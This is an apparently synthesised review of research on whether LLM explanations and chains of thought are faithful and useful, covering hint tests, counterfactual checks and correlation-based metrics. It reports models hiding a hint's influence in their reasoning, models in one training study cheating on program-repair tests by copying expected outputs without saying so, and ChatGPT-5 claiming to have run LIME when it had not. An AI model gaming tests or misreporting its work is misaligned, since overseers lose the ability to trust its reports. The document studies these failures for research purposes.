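# Judging the usefulness and faithfulness of structured and free-form LLM explanations

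## What LLM explanations look like and what they can be judged for

Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Most also explain their answers, either because a user asks for reasons or because the software shows some working beside the result. The explanation may be a paragraph of prose, a list of the words that mattered most, a numbered plan, a diagram or a few lines of code. People read these explanations for different purposes. An auditor who suspects that a lending model uses race wants to know what produced its decisions. A student with a physics problem mostly wants to know whether the answer is right. The same explanation can help the student and mislead the auditor, so researchers test separately whether an explanation is useful to its reader and whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

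### The explanations a user meets

Many current models write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. In reasoning models, which are trained to produce a great deal of this text, researchers call the raw version the reasoning trace. The company that runs the model decides whether users see it. DeepSeek's developer page *Thinking Mode* describes a field that returns the chain of thought with the answer. OpenAI's page *Reasoning models* describes only an optional summary, and Google also provides summaries of its models' raw thoughts. According to Anthropic's page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, a different model writes the summary, and the company's newer models hide the summary unless a developer requests it.

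A summary may leave out or tidy up parts of the reasoning trace, and the trace itself may not accurately describe how the model produced its answer, as tests that alter the input have shown. OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France mentions a passing idea of adding something about the history and art of Paris, but the answer is one plain sentence. A reader can't tell from the summary whether that idea played any part in producing the answer.

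Other explanations, called post-hoc explanations, are written after the answer to justify or account for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested two kinds with human readers, one that argued for the model's answer and one that argued both for and against it. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, but DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations and GPT-4o-mini wrote summaries of R1's traces. Neither the explanations nor the summaries were strictly self-explanations, which are accounts by the same model that gave the answer. V3 and GPT-4o-mini had no access to the computation inside R1.

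LLM explanations also differ in whether the model writes them before or after its answer. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes both orders, with x as the input, y as the answer and z as the explanation. A model that predicts first draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). A model that explains first draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z). The explanation can influence the answer only when it comes first, and even then it might not, because p(y | x, z) could be the same whatever z contains.

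*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, which is possible only if the explanation comes before the answer. It is explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model decided, which a post-hoc explanation could in principle do as well as any other.

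Explanations can also be sorted by form rather than timing. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations, most of them produced by human annotators, and divides the explanations into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Later work on LLMs has adopted these categories.

A highlight is a selection of words, phrases or sentences from the input. It should be short and suffice for the prediction without the rest of the text. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that it contains all the evidence for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a film review that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and says the reviewer won't waste any more words on it. The quoted phrase suffices to show that the review is negative, but it is not comprehensive, because a reader could guess the verdict from the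 remark about wasted words alone.

Free-text explanations are not limited to words from the input. In another example, the task is to decide whether a sentence about a race dog running on a track contradicts the statement that the dog is running around his yard. The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A highlight could not express this because the fact appears in neither sentence.

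Structured explanations are written in natural language, but their writers must follow rules that differ between datasets. Some datasets require particular phrases from the question, and others require a particular kind of inference. In WorldTree, a collection of school science questions, each explanation is a graph of about six facts linked by the words they share. Wiegreffe and Marasović acknowledge that structured explanations have no common definition. The class can include plans, as well as counterfactuals, which state how the answer would change if the input differed in one respect.

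### Two senses of "structured"

In studies of LLMs, "structured" can refer to what an explanation must contain or to how it is laid out on the page. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compare several formats that are structured in the first sense, including three prompting methods. Plan-and-Solve makes the model write a plan and then carry it out. Least-to-Most makes it break the problem into ordered subproblems. Buffer of Thoughts retrieves a general template from earlier solutions and fills it in for the current problem. A word list also restricts what the explanation contains, so it makes sense to count it as structured in this sense, even though Wiegreffe and Marasović put highlights in a separate class.

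Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, worked on display. They tagged the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in each solution to a mathematics problem, and then rendered the same solution as ordinary text, as separate steps, as lines resembling program code, or as a graph of nodes and links. The logic stayed fixed. (The three newer interfaces also added colours, a summary of the problem and playback buttons, so they changed rather more than the layout.)

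A simple way to tell the two senses apart is to imagine rewriting the explanation as one continuous paragraph. A graph like those of Zhou and colleagues would lose its structure, while a plan followed by its execution would keep it.

A rule about content could make an explanation more or less faithful because it changes what the model writes. If the model writes the explanation before it answers, the rule may also change the answer. Changing only how the explanation is displayed leaves its claims the same, so it cannot make the explanation more faithful, though it can make errors easier or harder to notice.

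Most structured formats did not begin as explanations either. Lim and colleagues list 25 reasoning methods with the criteria that earlier work used to evaluate them. The list gives task accuracy as a criterion for nearly all of them, but faithfulness for only one, Faithful CoT.

### One answer in four forms

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their formats with this question: if a bathroom is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, what is its area in square feet? Suppose a model correctly answers 50 square feet. Four possible explanations of that answer follow.

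| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Prose | Ten tiles of 6 inches make 60 inches, or 5 feet. Twenty tiles make 120 inches, or 10 feet. Multiplying 5 by 10 gives 50 square feet. |
| Word list | 10, 20, six-inch, square feet |
| Counterfactual | If the tiles had been 12 inches wide, the answer would have been 200 square feet. |
| Step graph | 10 tiles × 6 in → 60 in → 5 ft; 20 tiles × 6 in → 120 in → 10 ft; 5 ft × 10 ft → 50 sq ft |

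The model could also have reached 50 by taking a quarter of 200, since the floor holds 200 tiles and each covers a quarter of a square foot. If it did, the prose and the graph are false accounts of how it got its answer, even though their arithmetic is right. The word list and the counterfactual would still be true, because both methods use the same words and both give 200 for the larger tiles. These two forms are less likely to be wrong because they are consistent with more ways of reaching the answer.

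Each form can also be tested in its own way. An experimenter can test the word list by deleting "six-inch" and seeing whether the answer changes, and the counterfactual by giving the model the altered question and seeing whether it answers 200. The graph describes which values depend on which, so if the model really follows these links, changing 60 inches to 72 partway through should change the final answer to 60 square feet. The prose in the table is just as explicit, but prose explanations don't have to be. "I converted the tiles to feet and worked out the area" is also a prose explanation, and it gives an experimenter very little to test.

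### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that most later work follows. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that people should not judge faithfulness. If people already understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. They also object to scoring explanations against correct answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do. Finally, they want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

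Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what a person does, for instance by helping them reject a wrong answer or find a faulty step. Sun calls this utility and distinguishes it from plausibility, since a reader may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

An explanation can easily have one of the three properties without the others. A printout of every number the model computed to reach its answer would be completely faithful, but nobody could read it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation may track the decision process and still be too technical to support a decision.

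Conversely, an explanation can be convincing but misreport the model's process, as in an experiment by Siegel and colleagues. They gave a model a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model put 99.8% of its probability on "neutral", meaning that the sentence did not settle the matter. When they changed "building" to "greyish building", the model put 93.8% on "yes, it follows", and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation is plausible, but the man was sweeping the ground in the first version too, and the explanation does not mention "greyish", the only change. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the practical effects of such explanations, and imagine a judge who mistakes a plausible explanation for the real basis of a model's prediction that a defendant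 will reoffend.

An unfaithful explanation can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. The bathroom example is less contrived. A reader who can multiply can use the prose explanation to confirm the answer, however the model reached it.

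Herrewijnen and colleagues disagree with this conclusion at one point, arguing that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also recommend reading self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, rather than as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. This recommendation seems right wherever the reader can check the argument independently. But the auditor and the judge cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, because they need to know what led the model to its result, and they can't learn that from a good argument for the same result.

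The correctness of the answer is a fourth matter. If a model gets a problem wrong by multiplying 10 by 20 and answering 200 square feet, and reports having done exactly that, its explanation is faithful even though its answer is wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) accordingly treats the validity of a trace separately from its faithfulness. Experimenters also have to separate correctness from usefulness, since a format might look helpful merely because it came with better answers. To prevent this, Lim and colleagues kept only the problems that the model solved correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140 candidates.

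Most experiments on usefulness measure reliance, which means following the model's answer. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it, is rejecting it when it is right. Agreement with the model is only a rough sign of reliance, because a person may have reached the same answer alone. Some of the studies that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reviews therefore record people's first answers and count how often they switch to the model's. The most important ability is discrimination, which means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones, but it is easily confused with accepting more answers of both kinds. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time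 with one interface and 77.4% with a richer one. They also followed incorrect advice more often with the richer interface, at 64.6% compared with 56.2%, so the gap between the two rates grew only from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points. Because the advice was usually right, the share of trials that people handled correctly still rose from about 62% to 67%, and that total alone could be mistaken for evidence that the richer interface improved their judgment.

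## Testing free-form explanations by changing the input or the reasoning

Since nobody has a record of a model's real reasons to compare with its explanation, most tests of free-form explanations change one thing in a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that thing made a difference, and the experimenter can check whether the explanation mentions it. These tests need only the model's input and output text. Other tests change the written reasoning instead, to find out whether the answer depends on it.

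### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether an explanation mentions inserted words that changed the model's label. The model first labels an item and explains the label. A second program then tries short insertions at several places in the item until one changes the label. The model's explanation of the new label fails the test if it contains none of the inserted words.

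In one item, the model had to judge whether "a tall person in a suit" followed from a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra. It answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed its answer to "contradiction", but it explained this by saying that a man is not a tall person and did not mention "blue".

Atanasova and colleagues tried four set-ups of a small language model on three datasets. In the worst set-up for each dataset, 37% to 59% of the items had a failure of this kind. These figures don't measure the share of explanations that are unfaithful, because the program looks for insertions that cause trouble and would find more if it searched longer. The test also assumes that the inserted word is itself the reason for the change, although an insertion could instead make the model weigh some other part of the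 sentence differently. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the test, with 20 insertions per item that a GPT model wrote to read sensibly.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could pass this test every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The explanation would always include the inserted word, but it would also include every word that made no difference, so a reader wouldn't learn which words mattered. They also objected to treating an insertion as influential only if it changes the predicted label. Under that rule, an insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

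Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) addresses both problems. It measures the size of each insertion's effect by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's label probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

If three labels go from 10%, 80% and 10% to 5%, 15% and 80%, the changes add up to 1.4 and the distance is 0.7. The CCT is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. With m mentioned words and u unmentioned ones, it equals

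CCT = (mean TVD of mentioned − mean TVD of unmentioned) / (standard deviation of TVD) × √(m·u) / (m + u)

Suppose four insertions have distances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.316. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the mean distance is 0.8 for mentioned words and 0.2 for unmentioned ones, and the CCT is 0.6 / 0.316 × 0.5, or about 0.95. If they mention only the first and the last, both means are 0.5 and the CCT is zero. If they mention all four, there is no unmentioned group to compare, so the correlation is undefined. A model therefore gains nothing by mentioning everything, and to score above zero it has to mention influential words more often than the rest.

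The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers to common-sense questions from the ECQA dataset, it left out the influential word in only 24% of cases, its best result on the three datasets. But its CCT score on ECQA was the worst of the three, at 0.08, compared with 0.41 on a dataset of sentence pairs. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and irrelevant words almost equally often.

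Both tests match words rather than meanings, so a synonym can count as an omission, and an illogical explanation scores well if it contains the right words.

### Length and model size

In their 2025 study of verbosity, Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They also asked the instruction-tuned models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They tried a simpler version of the CCT, the phi-CCT, that records only whether the label changed, because many companies don't release label probabilities. The phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the original CCT scores, compared with 9% for the plain insertion test.

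Correlation favours short explanations, for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness. Random insertions seldom change an answer; on one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed the label given by Qwen 2.5 72B. Suppose that, at this rate, a concise explainer mentions 50% of the influential words and 5% of the others, while a thorough one mentions 95% and 50%. Both mention influential words at a rate 45 points higher than other words, but the phi-CCT is about 0.23 for the concise explainer and 0.11 for the thorough one. The thorough explainer scores lower because nearly all the inserted words are irrelevant, and it mentions half of those.

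Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called F-AUROC. For each length instruction, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and take the area under the outer boundary of the points. A model that is equally likely to mention influential words and other words scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Each of the two imaginary explainers would score 0.725 on its own, so the measure does not penalise the longer explanations just because influential words are rare.

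Larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure in the study. Siegel and colleagues warn that the tasks were ordinary common-sense ones, where an accurate model probably has no reasons that a person would disapprove of, so the faithful explanation is also the plausible one. The trend may not hold on other kinds of tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a measure based on predicting a model's other answers. On that measure, faithfulness rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but followed no clear pattern among proprietary models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural questions. Siegel and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping only the 5% of insertions that a model rated most natural, but an inserted adverb is still very different from the influences that an auditor worries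 about.

### Changing a whole concept

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed whole concepts, such as a person's gender or wealth. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

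To do this systematically, they have a helper model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with each concept altered or removed. The model under test then answers every version 50 times. The causal effect (CE) of a concept is the average difference between the answers to the altered versions and the answers to the original:

CE = average of D_KL(answers to altered question ‖ answers to original question)

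D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations, over the original and altered questions, that present the concept as having influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. Because each question contains few concepts, Matton and colleagues estimate the score with a statistical model that pools information from the whole dataset.

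One question described two volunteers at a bake sale. A low-income man was asking for help with the measurements while a rich man double-checked the oven temperature, and GPT-4o had to say who was generally incompetent.

| Concept | Effect on the answer (CE) | Effect implied by explanations (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
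| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The score was −0.34. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that what the men were doing was ambiguous. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help, although his behaviour was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had evidently helped trigger the refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues think safety training is the likely cause.

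Over 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking could easily be wrong. The kinds of failure are more informative. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out the effect of safety training, while GPT-3.5's more often left out the effect of social bias, which is arguably worse. On 30 medical exam questions, all three models scored 0.50 or less. In one case, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, the concept that affected its answer most.

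The method requires changing one concept without changing the others, which isn't always possible. When Mayne and colleagues applied it to breast cancer records, some of the rewritten records made no medical sense.

### Planting a hint

An experimenter can also plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) did this, for instance, by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the pattern, but their chains of thought did not mention it. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with reasoning models and six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1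 39% of the time.

Young ran a larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Young counted the hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Active parameter count explained almost none of the difference between models.

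How often models acknowledged a hint varied widely with the kind of hint. They acknowledged an answer they had supposedly given in an earlier conversation in 35.5% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer key obtained without authorisation in 79.4%.

These percentages depend on the wording of the hint and the choice of judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A different judging procedure, which searched for key phrases before consulting a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate of 98.9% instead of 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

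A user who sees only the final answer will learn much less. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% of traces and 0% of final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and keyword counts can't show whether an acknowledgement was suppressed or just omitted for brevity.

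Hint tests also need models that change their answers in response to hints. Mayne and colleagues argue that stronger models will do this less and less, until the tests have no cases left to score. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. The models Young tested were still swayed by hints, which on average changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most easily swayed, even though it got 87% of the questions right without a hint.

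### What silence about a hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any readable explanation leaves something out, as Jacovi and Goldberg also observed, so an explanation that omits the hint could still describe its other steps accurately.

Their first argument uses repeated sampling. They had small models write 128 chains of thought for each hinted question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

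faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. When the hint was hidden in formatting or in data about the question, more samples made little difference for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with more samples as a sign that the models often use the hint in their reasoning but don't have room to mention it.

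This argument is weak because different base rates of mentioning the hint could produce both patterns. A model that mentions the hint in a random 10% of its chains has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains, while a model that mentions it in 0.1% of them has a chance under 2%, so its curve looks flat. A user also normally reads one chain, not the best of 16.

Their second argument is better. Let x be the question, c the chain of thought written for it, and x_h and c_h the hinted question and the chain written for that. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

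direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, Zaman and Srivastava took a chain that the model had written after seeing the hint, but that did not mention the hint, and attached it to the question without the hint. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. Some of the hint's influence therefore reached the answer through the chain, perhaps because the chain gave reasons for the suggested option.

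An explanation that doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer is therefore incomplete, but the steps it does give may still be true and may still have influenced the answer. The omission alone matters to someone auditing a lending model, because a chain of thought that presents the influence of an applicant's race as arguments about income hides what the auditor is looking for. An omission can also make the stated reasons misleading. GPT-4o cited ambiguity in the bake-sale question, but that reason applied equally whether or not the question mentioned wealth, so it can't explain why the answers differed.

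Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model relied on it either, because a model may mention a hint while checking an answer it reached independently. Such cases are hard to judge. Zaman and Srivastava report that their judge detected real acknowledgements with 36% precision and 31% recall, though their conclusions held when they kept only chains of thought with no words from the hint.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

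In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already tested, without hints, whether a model's answers depend on its chain of thought. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the answer is the same as with the full reasoning, the missing sentences made no difference.

The experimenters also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The experimenters changed 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. The model clearly used the written reasoning here, since it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

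A model with 175 billion parameters relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. The full reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without any reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the reasoning much less for the science questions. On seven of eight tasks, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did.

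This does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger models are more faithful, because Lanham and colleagues tested causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the reasoning), while the insertion tests concern explanatory faithfulness. A capable model may not need to write out an easy sum, but it may still correctly describe how it adds.

Two further checks tested whether the reasoning text helped the model in ways other than through its stated content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering directly, so extra computing time alone did not help. Rewording the reasoning barely reduced accuracy, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words. These results come from 2023, before companies trained models to produce long reasoning traces.

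### Faithfulness as a flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, combine several of these ideas. They picture information passing from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters to the answer takes this route, and none of it goes straight from P to A. They set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who has read the chain has little doubt about the answer.
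- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt tells such a reader almost nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, they give the chain to a different model and measure how uncertain that model remains about the answer. For the other two, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, or piece of text, and compare the prompt's share of the total sensitivity with the chain's. This calculation requires access to the model's internal values, unlike the tests described so far. A cruder alternative is to block the model's access to the prompt or the chain and measure how much the answer probabilities change.

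Jia and colleagues tested the measures on cases where two models had changed their answers after a hint. A panel of four LLM judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored better on the uncertainty and sensitivity measures. DeepSeek scored better on the measure that blocks access to the chain, and Jia and colleagues advise against relying on that measure alone. This test is weak evidence because a measure that ranked the two models at random would get the expected order half the time. The test also treats acknowledging the hint as the standard for faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

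The definitions also have a gap. A chain of thought consisting only of "The answer is B" could meet all three requirements without giving any reason for the answer. It settles the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and changing B to C would change the answer. Information can pass through a text that doesn't describe it, just as a hint can act through a chain of thought that never mentions it.

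The account has been more useful for guiding training. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by copying the expected outputs into the program, and after ordinary training their reasoning almost never mentioned this. When only the positions in the chain of thought contributed directly to the training updates, the models still cheated, but their reasoning usually showed the copied outputs. In another experiment, they trained a model on mathematics without hints and then tested it with wrong ones. It followed the hints about as often as a conventionally trained model did, but when it did, its reasoning reflected the hint around 90% of the time. The conventional model's reasoning reflected the hints it followed less and less as training went on.

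## Whether constrained formats are more faithful than prose

It is often hard to decide whether a prose explanation mentions an influence. Constrained formats such as word lists and counterfactuals avoid much of this difficulty because each explanation specifies an experiment that anyone who can prompt the model can run.

### Three formats and their checks

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call these experiments self-consistency checks. A model answers a question and explains its answer in a fixed format. The experimenters then edit the question in line with the explanation and give the edited version to the same model. They use a new chat because in the old one the model could still see the request for an opposite answer and might go along with it.

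Take the sentence "I hate waking up early", which Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) use as an example in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. Suppose a model labels its sentiment negative. The three formats that Madsen and colleagues tested would work like this:

| Format | What the model writes | What the experimenters feed back | Label needed to pass |
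|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (feature attribution) | hate | I [REDACTED] waking up early | unknown |
| Redaction | I [REDACTED] waking up early | The model's own redacted sentence | unknown |
| Counterfactual | I love waking up early | The model's own edited sentence | positive |

If the model had listed "early" instead, the edited sentence would still contain "hate", so the label would presumably stay negative and the list would fail.

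A list can also fail the check when the word did matter. People who mention waking up early are often complaining, so a model might answer "negative" even with "hate" blanked out. The check only detects words whose removal changes the answer, so it misses a word that mattered if the rest of the sentence is enough to produce the same answer.

A model can also pass these checks too easily. Siegel and colleagues object that the word-list and redaction checks don't limit the number of words, so a model could pass by blanking out everything. Madsen and colleagues accept this in principle but did not see it happen. They also point out that a model could pass the counterfactual check without any insight into its own workings if it imitates people well both when it labels text and when it edits it. Its explanations would then be faithful only because it happened to label text for the same reasons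 people do.

Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using four tasks. No format was consistently the most faithful. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful format for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model wrote faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only on a test of textual inference and a simple set of reading questions. Rewording the prompts made little difference to that model's results, so they probably don't depend on the particular wording.

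They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a favourable review for a negative one could pass by returning it unchanged when asked for a negative version. The precaution is sensible, but it means the results don't show how well models explain their mistakes.

An experimenter learns less from a failed check than from a passed one, because another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. But an ordinary user asks once, in their own words, so Madsen and colleagues treat even one failing prompt as a serious problem. They see no reason to trust free-form explanations more than constrained ones, since nobody can check the free-form ones this way.

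### Training models to pass

Doi and colleagues tried to raise the pass rates by training, and tested whether training in one format helped with the others. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, the relation between two sentences and the topics of news items.

The true explanations are unknown, so they constructed likely ones. For each word w in an input x, they measured how much the probability of the model's own label ŷ fell when they blanked the word out:

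influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The one-word list contained only the most influential word. The redaction blanked out that word, and the counterfactual replaced it with one that suited the second most likely label. The models were then trained on about 50,000 such explanations for each format and task.

Pass rates rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and format. For the larger model on tweets, they rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for word lists, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redactions and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Training on the correct labels instead improved the rates little and often lowered them.

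These rates are low partly because the explanations could use only one word. Doi and colleagues searched every word in a sample of tweets and removed the most influential one from each, but the larger model's label changed in only 30.4% of them. This is roughly the best that any one-word list could do. The untrained model's own lists scored 13.4% on tweets from the same source, so about four-fifths of their failures were probably unavoidable because no single word decided the label.

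Training a model in one format also improved its performance in the others. A model that had learned to list influential words became better at deleting or replacing them. Some transfer is to be expected, because all three kinds of training example came from the same influential word, and finding that word is most of what each format requires.

Gains carried over less well to new tasks. Training the larger model on word lists for tweets raised its word-list scores by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news items, but redactions and counterfactuals showed no reliable gain. When Doi and colleagues let the models use more than one word and compared explanations of equal length, again only word lists improved consistently.

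The paper did not test prose, so it is unknown whether a model that has learned to pick out "hate" would also write a more truthful paragraph about its reasons. According to the paper, extending the method to a chain of thought would be hard because each step in a faithful example would have to influence the later steps as well as the answer.

### When two explanations of the same answer disagree

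A model can also explain one answer in two formats, and the two explanations should be consistent. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera on two shopping sites. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B judged pairs of records from ten datasets, three of which the researchers created for the study. With each answer, the model scored the importance of every feature (either a whole field, such as the product name, or a single word) and wrote a counterfactual pair of records that should reverse the answer.

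In one illustration, the records describe a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, which don't match. The scores might be 0.8 for "D850", 0.6 for "D750" and 0.1 for "full-frame", while the counterfactual changes "D850" to "D750". Teofili and colleagues measure agreement between the two explanations as

agreement = sum of the scores of changed features / sum of all scores

If no other word has a score, agreement here is 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53.

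Agreement, averaged over the datasets, ranged from 0.06 to 0.78 for whole fields, depending on the model and the prompt, and from 0.03 to 0.25 for single words. On average, at most 5% of the words that a counterfactual changed were among the highest-scoring words.

Low agreement on single words doesn't prove that either explanation is false. Records in one dataset averaged 776 words, so the scores could be spread very thinly, and a counterfactual that rewrites a long description changes far more words than can rank at the top. But the scores were also unstable. When Teofili and colleagues changed the style of prompt, the rankings of fields from Claude and Llama often correlated at between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. Scores for whole fields also often had almost no relation to the scores the same model gave the words inside them.

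The scores look like measurements, so Teofili and colleagues asked each model 20 times how it had calculated them. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, an algorithm that alters the input many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting answers. It supplied the equations but had not run the algorithm, and in several replies it said that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude consistently described a rule of thumb and said that it had not run LIME. Llama's account changed from one record to the next.

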